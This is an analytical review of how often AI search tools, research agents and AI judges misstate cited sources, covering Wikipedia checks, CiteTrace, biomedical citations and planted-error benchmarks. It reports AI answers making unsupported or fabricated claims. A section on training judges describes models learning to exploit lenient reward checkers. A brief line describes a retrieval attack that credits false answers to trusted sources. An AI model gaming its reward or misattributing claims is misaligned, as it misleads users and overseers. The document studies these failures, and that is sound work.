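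Side first searches a collection of 134 million web pages for possible sources. A language model then scores each passage of the existing source and the candidates against the claim, and each document gets the score of its best passage. If a candidate scores higher than the existing source, Side recommends the candidate. The scores only rank documents by how likely they are to support the claim. Petroni and colleagues did not train Side to decide whether a source supports a claim, because they wanted to help editors choose what to check first.

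The test of Side's ranking mixed citations from Wikipedia's highest-quality articles with citations that editors had tagged as failing verification. When Side flagged enough citations to catch 15% of the tagged ones, about 90% of its flags were correct. But a crude rule based only on how specific the web address was also did surprisingly well, because many of the tagged citations linked to general pages, such as a newspaper's home page. Such links are much easier to detect than an altered number in a sentence that cites the right article.

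Side was not directly trained to detect altered claims either. It learned to score the source that Wikipedia editors had chosen above other pages from the search. Its training did not pair the same source with correct and altered versions of a sentence, such as one with 1783 and one with 1785.

Petroni and colleagues also asked 43 Wikipedia users to choose between sources for claims with low scores, without telling them which source came from Side. The users preferred the existing source in 16% of cases and Side's suggestion in 26%, and they wanted neither in most of the rest. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only 106 judgments.

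Paid crowd workers judged a larger set, but they saw only one passage from each source and agreed with one another little better than chance about whether it contained evidence. The researchers rechecked 136 citations for which the workers had found no evidence. They agreed that there was none for 41.3% and found partial evidence for another 18.2%. For 30.2%, the text of the source fully supported the claim, often across several passages. For the rest, the evidence was behind a paywall or in material, such as video, that the system had not captured.

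### The Wikimedia Foundation's trial

In *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, another Phabricator task, a Foundation researcher divides automatic checking into extracting the claim, fetching the source and judging whether the source supports the claim. The researcher began the Foundation's own trial with 300 edits to English Wikipedia from December 2025 that appeared to add a reference.

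| Stage | Edits remaining |
|---|---|
| Sample | 300 |
| Revision still available | 292 |
| Claim and web address extracted | 251 |
| Website returned a page | 192 |

Of the 41 edits that dropped out during extraction, 20 cited something without a web address, such as a book. Another 8 had no clear claim, often because the reference was in a table, and 13 contained no new reference. After extraction, 46 websites blocked the request or had no such page, and 13 did not respond. Another 10% or so of sources seemed to load but were unusable, for example because the page showed only an abstract or a paywall notice. Overall, the researcher estimated that a checker could not give a verdict on almost half of new citations.

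If unsupported claims are equally common whether or not their sources can be read, a verifier that caught every one whose source it could read would still miss nearly half of them. Blocked pages can also cause false alarms if a program treats an error message as the text of the source.

The researcher then judged the first 51 claims by hand. The source fully supported about 30% of them, partly supported 25% and did not support 25%. About 10% of the sources were not in English, and another 10% were paywalled, broken or redirected. All 51 claims came from editors with fewer than ten edits, so they don't represent Wikipedia as a whole. A volunteer found far fewer unsupported claims in a separate set of test cases they had built, and the researcher agreed that the volunteer's figure was probably closer to the rate across Wikipedia.

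Partial support was common because most sentences contained several claims. One sentence said that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. The researcher split this into four parts. The table checks each part against two invented sources. Source A describes Soundgarden as one of the first grunge bands on a major label, A&M, but gives no year. Source B reports only that the band signed to A&M in 1989.

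| Part of the claim | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Soundgarden signed to A&M | Yes | Yes |
| It did so in 1989 | No | Yes |
| A&M is a major label | Yes | No |
| Soundgarden is a grunge band and was one of the first to sign to a major label, in 1989 | All but the year | No |

Neither source supports the whole sentence alone, but the two together do. How the sentence is split also affects the result, because the missing year belongs to two of the parts and so counts against source A twice. The researcher expected other people to count three to five parts. The first fifty claims averaged 4.5 parts, and some had more than ten.

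Wikipedia's editors would probably be more lenient than a program that required evidence for every part of a claim. The researcher suspected that many editors would accept a source that presented the 1989 signing as unusual, and would rely on other sources for A&M's status as a major label. In an informal test on 37 claims, gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did well on unsupported claims but rejected five that the researcher had accepted. It rejected two because the program had failed to extract the source's publication date, and two because it required evidence for a minor detail, such as Sabrina Carpenter's being American. The fifth rejection depended on whether a few examples justify the word "many".

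False rejections would add up quickly at Wikipedia's scale. Editors using the site's visual editor made 78,460 edits that added a citation in December 2025. A checker that could read half of the sources would assess about 40,000 edits a month. If half of those claims had full support and the checker wrongly flagged 10% of that half, it would produce 2,000 false rejections a month. The Foundation has therefore been considering whether to show the results to newcomers, who could fix their own references, or only to experienced editors who review recent changes. A volunteer in the discussion worried that false rejections would discourage new editors.

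By April 2026 the Foundation's team had chosen models with 4 billion to 397 billion parameters to compare but had not posted their error rates. In July Wiki Education was still looking for a way to automatically check claims against their sources across Wikipedia. In October, as 林 reports, volunteers were still opening sources themselves to check AI-written passages, with help from a volunteer-built tool that also makes mistakes.

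## How often AI search answers misstate the pages they link

Wikipedia editors can check references that others add, but an AI search tool writes a new answer for each user, who is usually the only person who could check its links. In tests from 2026, most links worked and led to relevant pages, but many of the claims attached to them lacked support. The share of unsupported claims is much less certain than it appears from the published figures.

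### The CiteTrace test

CiteTrace is a dataset of AI search answers. Its 11,200 questions are post titles from 28 Stack Exchange communities, 400 from each, where users answer one another's questions on subjects such as law, cooking and programming. Ten models from five companies answered every question between 26 March and 9 April 2026, each using its own company's search tool. The 112,000 answers contain about 1.27 million claim-citation pairs.

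The team then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini compare each claim with its page. The team dropped pages that would not download and claims that couldn't be evaluated, such as fragments of code, which left 761,495 claim-page pairs. GPT-4o-mini gave each pair one of five labels.

| Score | Label | Meaning | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% |
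| 4 | Amplified | The claim is more certain, broader or more general than the page | 7.1% |
| 3 | Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| 2 | Misattributed | The page has related content but applies it to something else | 6.1% |
| 1 | Fabricated | The page does not contain the claim | 24.5% |

The team counts only scores of 1 and 2 as failures, which gives its main result, a failure rate of 30.6%. The team writes in its abstract that these citations "distort their sources", but in four fifths of them the judge could not find the claim on the page. Overstatements, which do distort a source, score 4 and count as passes, as do claims that the page contradicts. Counting every score below 5 as a failure would raise the rate to 38.8%.

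A "fabricated" claim in this scheme can be true, because the label describes only what the judge found on the page. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models.

| Model | Unsupported claims | Unsuitable sources | Links to official sources | Links to blogs and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% |
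| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 19.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.3% | 31.2% | 13.0% |

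### Faithful answers from weaker sources

The third column of this table concerns the choice of source, which the team scored from 1 to 5 according to subject and type of publisher. On medical subjects, a health agency or a research paper scores 5 and a blog scores 1, but on programming, a programmers' forum scores 5. Ten experts in each subject rated the same combinations of subject and publisher type, and their average ratings correlated at 0.94 with the team's scores. Overall, 27.1% of citations scored 1 or 2, compared with 38.3% for medicine, law and finance.

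The models with the fewest unsupported claims tended to cite less suitable sources. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated a sentence from a fitness app's blog almost word for word. The blog fully supports the claim but is a poor authority on medicine. GPT-5 took far more of its citations from official sources, but the judge found 42.3% of its claims unsupported.

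The team calls this a trade-off, but the results don't show that a model has to give up one quality to gain the other. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had about half the rate of unsupported claims that plain Sonar did, and its share of unsuitable sources was only 1.5 points higher. The pattern comes mainly from differences between five companies, which is a small sample for inferring a general rule.

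The team also reports that the choice of provider explains 88% to 96% of the variance in citation quality, but these percentages describe differences between the models' average scores. For the support score, the published sums of squares and standard deviation imply that the provider explains only about 7% of the variance between individual citations. A company's average is therefore a poor guide to the quality of any one citation.

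### What the AI judge read

The team could download 58.3% of the distinct web addresses, which covered 63.2% of the claim-citation pairs. Bot blocking and pages that needed a full browser caused about half of the failures, and PDFs and other documents caused another quarter. Forums blocked the most requests, and 67.9% of their addresses failed, compared with 19.6% for news sites.

Even if the judge made no mistakes on the pairs it saw, the failure rate among all 1.27 million pairs could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on the pairs it didn't see. The team calls its rates conservative lower bounds. That is plausible for unsuitable sources, because forums and blogs were the hardest to download, but it doesn't follow for unsupported claims.

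Some of the downloads that succeeded also look incomplete. The first 54 rows of the dataset all come from answers to one question about etiquette in university locker rooms. The judge failed 36 of these pairs, 18 of which cite the same Stack Exchange thread. The dataset lists that thread's text as 104 characters long, far too short for a discussion with several answers. The team's filter rejected texts under 50 characters and those with known error messages, so a short notice could get through. The judge apparently labelled all 18 claims "fabricated" without seeing the discussion.

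One of these claims, about the awkwardness of such encounters, also cites a professor's blog, where the judge found support for it. Because the team scored each pair of claim and source separately, the same sentence counts once as supported and once as fabricated.

The judge probably saw no more than the first 10,000 characters of most long pages, so it would have marked a claim as fabricated if the evidence came later. The team instructed the judge to read the entire text and allowed up to 50,000 characters per page, but 19 of the 54 rows give a length of exactly 10,000 characters, which suggests a cut at that point. The team's estimate of its computing use also suggests that pages were cut. It put the total input at 2.7 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and about 1.45 million of its requests to the judge included page text. The average was therefore at most 1,860 tokens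 per request, or roughly 7,000 characters including the instructions.

The team reproduces three citations as examples of unsupported claims, but two of the examples are doubtful. In one, Grok described the layers of YOLO v1, an image-recognition network, and cited a tutorial about it. A keyword search of the tutorial's text looked for nine technical terms, including "convolutional", and found none. A complete tutorial on a convolutional network would almost certainly use that word. The searched text was 10,022 characters long, so it was probably only the beginning of the tutorial.

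In the other example, GPT-5 stated that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, citing a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page with estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths. The judge called the claim fabricated, and a keyword search for "99.4%" found nothing. But 921,000 is 0.63% of 146.6 million, so a careful reader could work out the figure from the page. The source therefore supports the claim under Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support.

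Web pages also go offline or change. GPT-5 cited a US government climate report whose website had gone offline in June 2025, nine months before the test. The address included a tag from OpenAI's search system, so the model may have used an older stored copy. A page can also stay online while its text changes between the model's search and the team's download.

Three people checked the labels that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave to 200 pairs, and the labels matched their majority verdict on 90.5%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini can compare a claim with a text, but much weaker evidence about the citations themselves, because the judge and a human can both label a claim unsupported when the text they are given is only a 104-character notice.

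The team also matched text to sources differently across companies, which weakens comparisons between them. Anthropic and Google indicate which passage of an answer belongs to each source. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the team used the last two sentences before each link, which could include a statement the link was not meant to support. This method may have contributed to the failure rates of OpenAI and xAI, which were the highest.

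Most of these faults would inflate the 30.6% figure, but excluding overstatements and contradictions lowers it. The figure is best read as the result of one automated procedure applied to models from 2025 and early 2026.

### Answers with at least one failure

In the CiteTrace study, 96.1% of answers from the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast had at least one failed citation. A citation could fail because its claim was unsupported, its source was unsuitable, or its source had the wrong purpose for the question, such as a sales page cited for a fact. The abstract states that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but the figure is a share of answers, and no users took part in the study.

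A later passage of the same study gives "up to 90%" instead, which matches no maximum in the results. The closest is 91.8%, the share of the same model's answers with at least one unsupported claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share on that narrower measure, at 35.6%.

These shares depend heavily on how many links an answer contains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 evaluated citations per answer, and 13.1% of them failed. If every answer had that many citations and failures were independent, about 83% of answers would contain at least one failed citation. The actual share was 62.9%, so failures probably cluster in certain answers.

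Figures for medical answers are similarly high when one unsupported statement fails the whole response. In SourceCheckup, a test published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, up to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. A response can fail even when its sources support most of its statements.

### Longer reports and deeper searches

Deep research agents write longer texts with many more citations. *Cited but Not Verified* describes a May 2026 test in which 14 models searched the web and wrote reports. A program extracted each claim and its links, and an AI judge checked whether each linked page was relevant and whether it supported the facts. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain.

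For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant. The share of claims that passed the factual check ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. The lowest share among all 14 models was 24.4%, for an open model. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of its claims passed the factual check.

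The program may have made some of these scores look worse. When a paragraph had one link at its end, the program assigned that link to all the uncited sentences before it. Many writers use references this way, but the rule also attributes to the source any sentence that the model added from memory or took from elsewhere. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions in order to adjust it, but they published no error rate.

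The test set had 130 questions, but the scores may come from fewer. The share of questions for which each model produced a usable report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%. Those percentages are possible with 30 questions but not with 130.

The researchers also varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page visits, two models could make. They report that factual support fell by about 42 percentage points, averaged over the two models, as the limit rose from 2 calls to 150.

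| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fell by more than half, from 79.3% to 37.3%, but the two models declined differently. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and another 20 between 100 and 150, with little change in between. Claude Opus 4.6 declined gradually and levelled off after 50 calls. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% for both models throughout, so a test of those alone would not have shown the decline.

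The researchers suggest that models confuse facts when they combine too many sources. That is plausible, but longer reports could also contain more uncited sentences, which the program would assign to a later link. Small samples may explain some of the jumps, since 78.6% could mean as few as 11 of 14 claims. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, higher than at any limit above 2 calls in this experiment, even though leading models made between 73 and 211 calls in the main test. The evidence that deeper search reduces support is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it does so.

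A low support score doesn't show whether a model misread a source or cited the wrong one. *DeepTRACE*, an audit method for AI search engines and research agents, can separate these faults. It splits an answer into statements and builds two grids, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. In the invented answer about American independence, suppose the sentence about the vote in Congress cites passage C, on the colonies' population, but passage A supports it. The two grids differ, and changing the citation fixes the sentence. If the treaty sentence says 1785 and cites passage B, the support grid shows no source for it, so the claim itself needs correcting. CiteTrace could not make this distinction because it compared claims only with the sources they cited.

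### Biomedical references

Scientific references are easier to trace than web pages because each article in the PubMed database has a permanent number. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) used these numbers to separate invented references from unsupported claims. Three open models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, searched biomedical databases to answer unsettled research questions. Only about 35 of their 4,863 citations (0.7%) named a record that does not exist.

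One answer reported that a Covid-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic illness. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, but the article number it gave was for a study of eye disease.

An AI judge compared the real citations with the titles and abstracts of the cited articles and found that 15.9% did not support their claims. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the share at 10.6%. Jeong calls all of these "wrong-paper" citations, but the judges decided only whether the article supported the claim, so some could cite the right article for an altered claim.

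The first judge was GLM-5.1, one of the three models tested. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own citations, since it rejected 56.7% of its 97, compared with 20.2% of Qwen3.6's and 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's. The judges read only abstracts, which may have left out some evidence, but checking 149 citations against full texts gave a similar rate, 16.1%. People without medical training flagged fewer citations than the judges did and agreed with them only moderately at best. Medical experts had not yet checked the results.

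The failure rate depends more on how partial support is counted than on the choice of judge. In the paper's results table, GLM-5.1 found full support for 37.4% of the citations and partial support for 46.7%. Counting partial support as failure would raise the failure rate from 15.9% to 62.6%. The paper's text gives 28.1% for partial support, which doesn't fit the other shares in the table.

Jeong also corrected two errors in the audit that had looked like model errors. The first version counted articles as missing when a busy database temporarily refused requests, which overstated the number of invented references more than tenfold. In about 11% of cases, the program had extracted a fragment of the reference instead of the claim, so the judge had no claim to assess and rejected the fragment. CiteTrace's 104-character thread looks like the same kind of mistake, but it remained in the data.

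In Jeong's study, a model had written a reference answer to each question. Almost all of the article numbers in these answers were real, but in a sample of about 360 citations, roughly 74% of the articles did not support the claims they were cited for. Jeong therefore did not use the reference answers as a source of correct citations.

### Human authors

People also misstate sources without using AI. A 1980 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported four documented cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received narcotics and had no history of addiction. For decades, authors cited it as evidence that addiction is rare in people treated with opioids, although the letter covered only hospital patients.

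The later claim also covers people who take opioids at home for chronic pain, whom the letter did not study, although the reference is real, the subject is right, and four in 11,882 is a low rate, about 0.03%. A supported version would be "Among 11,882 hospital patients given narcotics, four cases of addiction were documented". Dropping the word "hospital" would make it an overstatement. The broader claim would probably score 4 ("amplified") on the CiteTrace scale and would not count towards the 30.6%.

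Baethge and Jergas estimated an 8.0% rate of major errors in medical writing. At that rate, a paper that used 30 sources once each would have a 92% chance of at least one major error, if errors were independent. This is the human counterpart of CiteTrace's 96%.

The 8.0% figure for medical authors and the 30.6% figure for AI search tools measure different things, so they don't show that the tools are almost four times as bad. For the medical estimate, people compared journal articles with the articles they cited. CiteTrace used a small model to compare short answers with whatever text it could download from the web. A claim that broadened a finding could count as an error in the medical estimate but pass in CiteTrace, and a blocked page could count as a failure only in CiteTrace.

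Jeong's figures of 10.6% to 15.9% are closer in subject, since those citations are also to biomedical research. But the judges there were models reading abstracts, and the agents were answering unsettled questions. Journal authors, by contrast, choose their topics, usually know the literature, and have reviewers and editors who can catch mistakes before publication.

The method can produce a high rate even for text that people wrote. Walden and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, and it classified 29.5% of claims in Wikipedia biographies as unsupported, almost the same as CiteTrace's rate for AI answers. A fair comparison would apply one procedure to human and AI answers to the same questions. CiteTrace's questions would suit this well because Stack Exchange users have already answered many of them, sometimes with links.

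## Nineteen kinds of planted error tested on eight AI judges

The failure rates for AI search answers come from AI judges, so they are only as reliable as those judges. One way to test a judge is to plant errors in a cited text and see which ones it accepts. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models this way.

The Deep-Research Citation Benchmark is a single long report on 25 topics, including Amtrak, black holes, beekeeping and Bhutanese music. The researchers generated an overview of each topic with cited sources, then edited about 60% of the cited claims, some more than once. The parsing program from *Cited but Not Verified* split the report into 624 claim-citation pairs. For each pair, every judge decided whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim.

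### The nineteen edits

The nineteen kinds of edit fall into four groups. The invented examples in this table alter the earlier sentence about the Treaty of Paris, in which Britain recognised American independence in 1783.

| Group | Edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | Wrong date, number, entity, location or attribution; wrong order of magnitude; near miss; outdated information; fabricated detail | The treaty dates from 1785 |
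| Changed meaning | Negation; reversed causation; semantic drift; partial truth | Britain refused to recognise American independence |
| Changed strength | Overgeneralization; exaggeration; minimization | Britain recognised the independence of all its colonies |
| Changed source or topic | Source mismatch; irrelevant claim; fact from another topic | The sentence cites a passage on the colonies' population |

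The sixteen edits in the first three groups normally leave the citation on topic, so a relevance check would miss them. The other three take it off topic. A source mismatch keeps the claim but links it to a real page about something else, and the remaining two edits insert a claim that the source doesn't discuss.

According to the benchmark's labels, 79.3% of the sources are relevant but only 18.4% support their claims. If every supporting source is also relevant, about 380 of the 509 unsupported pairs (75%) have a relevant source.

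The team defines most of the edits by comparison with the truth, not with the source. An outdated figure, for example, is wrong today, but an old source may still support it. The type of edit therefore doesn't show whether the source supports the claim, so the team labelled the pairs for support separately.

### From "infinite" to "finite"

One edited claim describes the Taylor series as "a finite sum of terms" that approximates a function near a point. A Taylor series is normally an infinite sum, such as 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 + … for *eˣ*. Stopping after a few terms gives a Taylor polynomial, which is also used to approximate functions, so the rest of the sentence still sounds right.

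The claim cites a free calculus textbook published by OpenStax. The parsing program first extracts the sentence and its link as a pair. The judge then checks relevance and should output 1, because the textbook covers Taylor series. It checks support next and should output 0, because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

The judges often mixed up the two questions. One criterion in the relevance prompt is whether the page provides "supporting information for the claims", so a judge could reject an on-topic source because the claim was wrong. All eight judges passed fewer sources as relevant than were labeled relevant, with pass rates from 42.9% to 72.0%.

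### Equal scores, opposite errors

Leung and colleagues report each judge's F1 score for the "supported" label when testing factual support. They show each judge's error rates in a chart but give only two of the support rates as numbers. The rates below are calculated from the published F1, Cohen's kappa and share of supported pairs. The calculated rates match the two published numbers and should be accurate to about one percentage point.

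| Judge | Relative cost | F1 | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.671 | 13.9% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.708 | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.724 | 9.6% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.710 | 4.9% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.750 | 2.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.726 | 2.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.649 | 2.4% | 47.0% |
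| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.670 | 2.0% | 45.2% |

A judge's price is a poor predictor of its F1 score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.026 below Claude Opus 4.6 at about a twenty-eighth of the cost. The 95% confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap, even those of the lowest scorer (0.56 to 0.72) and the highest (0.68 to 0.82). Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges are statistically indistinguishable on factual support.

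That conclusion is too strong. All eight judged the same pairs, so comparing their verdicts pair by pair could reveal differences that overlapping intervals hide. Their false acceptance rates also differ by far more than chance would explain. GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 71 of the 509 unsupported pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 10, yet their F1 scores are almost identical. The formula shows why:

> F1 = 2 × correct acceptances ÷ (2 × correct acceptances + false acceptances + false rejections)

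> GPT-5.4-mini: 2 × 94 ÷ (2 × 94 + 71 + 21) = 0.671

> Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2 × 63 ÷ (2 × 63 + 10 + 52) = 0.670

F1 adds the two kinds of error together, so a lenient judge and a strict one can get the same score. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the verdicts. Of the pairs that GPT-5.4-mini accepted, 43% were unsupported, compared with 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When the judge supplies the reward

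Developers also use AI judges in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leung and colleagues didn't train a model with their judges, but other experiments suggest how the two kinds of error would affect training.

Suppose a claim earns 1 point if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, a supported claim would earn 0.82 on average and an unsupported one 0.14, a gap of 0.68. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages would be 0.55 and 0.02, a gap of 0.53. The gap equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mainly slow learning as long as this gap is above zero. By this measure, GPT-5.4-mini would be the better judge to use in training, even though it is more lenient.

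But a judge's errors usually follow patterns that a model can learn to exploit. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by training models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. When a checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the models learned to avoid the format, and training was only delayed. When a checker accepted wrong answers close to the right number, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. A citation judge that accepts slightly wrong figures could stall training in the same way.

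In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with AI judges. They trained a model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, three stronger models reviewed the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit, and the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or merely matched its topic.

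With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. That model has the lowest F1 in the citation benchmark but also one of the lowest false acceptance rates. The tasks differ, but this is a reason not to choose a training judge by F1 alone.

Leung and colleagues recommend making judges less strict, because they consider rejecting supported claims to be the main failure. They expect a model trained with a strict judge to hedge too much or cite too little. Every judge does have a higher false rejection rate than false acceptance rate, but the three most lenient judges wrongly accepted more claims than they wrongly rejected. Since false acceptances can also do more damage in training, loosening a judge could make the trained model worse.

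A reward's design can also favour altered claims. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent with a reward that partly depends on its citations. For each cited claim, a judge gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for support and 1 or 0 for relevance, and the claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two. The judge's instructions let it rate a claim "partially supported" even when a small part of the claim contradicts the source. The altered Taylor sentence could therefore get 0.5 for support and 1 for relevance, a score of 0.67. Without a citation it would probably score 0, so the agent gains by citing a source that contradicts the claim.

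Published accuracy figures don't always show which way a judge errs. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that the judge for its citation-based reward agreed with human assessments on 95.1% of 164 criteria. That percentage alone doesn't show how many of the about eight disagreements were false acceptances.

### Who decided the correct answers

Six models proposed the benchmark's labels, and a human reviewer then checked them all. The models disagreed on 378 of the 1,248 decisions, 263 about relevance and 115 about support, and the reviewer decided those cases. On the disputed support decisions, individual models matched the reviewer's label only 43% to 67% of the time.

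Two of the six labelling models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges tested. GPT-5-mini got the highest F1 for relevance and Opus 4.6 the highest for support. Leung and colleagues argue that their findings on cost and quality don't result from this overlap, partly because the disputed cases allow a comparison independent of the six models. In those cases GPT-5-mini still scored highest on relevance, but Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672 on support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780.

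Neither the full results nor the disputed cases give a fair comparison. When all six models agreed, their answer usually became the label, so the full results favour the two of them that were also tested. Most of those two models' errors should therefore be among the disputed cases, which puts them at a disadvantage there. This bias and the overlapping intervals make the support ranking of Opus 4.6 uncertain.

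The models' verdicts may also have influenced the reviewer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people who labelled the themes in conversation excerpts. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, and the model then scored higher against the resulting labels. Identifying themes is more subjective than checking a date, so the effect may be smaller for citations.

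Reviewing model verdicts can also improve labels. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields, including some claims with planted errors. Working alone, they got 60.8% of the hidden test claims right. After four rounds of reviewing evidence and verdicts from AI agents, they got 90.9% right. Human review of model verdicts is therefore a reasonable way to label the citation benchmark, but a second reviewer who hadn't seen the verdicts would have shown how much they influenced the labels.

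### Unedited claims that still fail

If about 60% of the 624 pairs contain an edit, about 250 do not. Only 115 pairs are labelled as supported, so at least about 135 of the unedited pairs (54%) lack support. The share is higher if any edited claims are still supported.

This estimate assumes that edits are as common among pairs as among claims. The paper also contradicts itself about how many claims were edited. One passage says most were unedited, but a figure caption and an appendix both say about 60% were edited. If most claims were unedited, at least 63% of the unedited pairs would lack support.

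Leung and colleagues write that they kept the share of supported pairs low to make the test hard, but that doesn't explain why so many claims failed without an edit. Most likely, the original overviews already had poor citations. A pass rate of 46% for the unedited pairs would fit the range that *Cited but Not Verified* found for research agents. The parsing program's rule for links at the end of a paragraph may add to the problem.

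The Taylor series example may have this fault. It links to the first volume of OpenStax's calculus textbook, but OpenStax covers Taylor series in the second. If the judges saw only the first volume, the original sentence with "infinite" would have lacked support too.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, also found that text without a planted error can contain other errors. They changed one fact in a set of source passages, had models answer questions from the changed passages, and asked judges to compare the answers with the original passages. People then reviewed 25 cases where a judge had flagged an answer that seemed to have avoided the planted error. They found no false alarms. Some answers contained other real errors, some had been mislabelled, and the rest were unclear.

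Leung and colleagues rightly labelled every pair instead of assuming that unedited claims were supported. But the false acceptance rates in their benchmark count planted errors together with citations that were faulty from the start.

### Results for each kind of edit

Averaged over all eight judges, the rejection rate for edited claims ranged from about 86% for the hardest kinds of edit (wrong attribution, minimization and partial truth) to close to 100% for negation and semantic drift. The paper gives no separate figures for the other fourteen kinds. Small differences between kinds mean little, because each kind would cover only about 20 pairs if the edits were spread evenly, and some claims had several edits.

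The 86% rejection rate overstates how well the judges detect these changes, because a judge can reject an edited claim without noticing the edit. On average, the judges accepted about 110 of the 624 pairs. Even if all of these were unedited, the judges must have rejected at least 56% of the unedited pairs. Some of the edited claims would therefore have been rejected without the edit.

A better test would give the judges each claim before and after the edit, using only claims that the source originally supported. Selvam and Ghosh come closer to this. Their three judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that had adopted the planted error, but raised no flags in 42 verdicts on answers that gave the original fact. There were only 14 such answers, but the comparison is better evidence that the judges were reacting to the changed fact.

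## Small overstatements that AI judges let through

The edits in Leung and colleagues' benchmark include plain errors, such as wrong dates and reversed meanings, and the judges saw only the edited claims. ForceBench, a test that Wang and colleagues ran in May 2026, uses subtler changes. For each item, it gives the judges a cited passage, a claim that the passage supports, and a slightly stronger claim that goes beyond the passage.

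Wang and colleagues call this kind of failure "citation laundering", meaning that a related citation makes an overly strong claim appear justified. *CiteShade* (2026) instead uses the term for an attack in which someone who controls one retrieved document gets a system to give a wrong answer and credit it to a trusted source.

### Five ways to strengthen a claim

The examples in this table are shortened from ForceBench.

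| What changes | Supported claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking the epilepsy drug sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with up to a 40% risk of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child | Taking it results in up to a 40% risk |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–62 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | In a trial, one drug was not superior to another for prolonged seizures in children | It was not superior for patients with prolonged seizures |
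| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | There are currently nine |
| Number | Ebola's reproduction number is typically about 1.5 to 2.0 | It is 2.0 |

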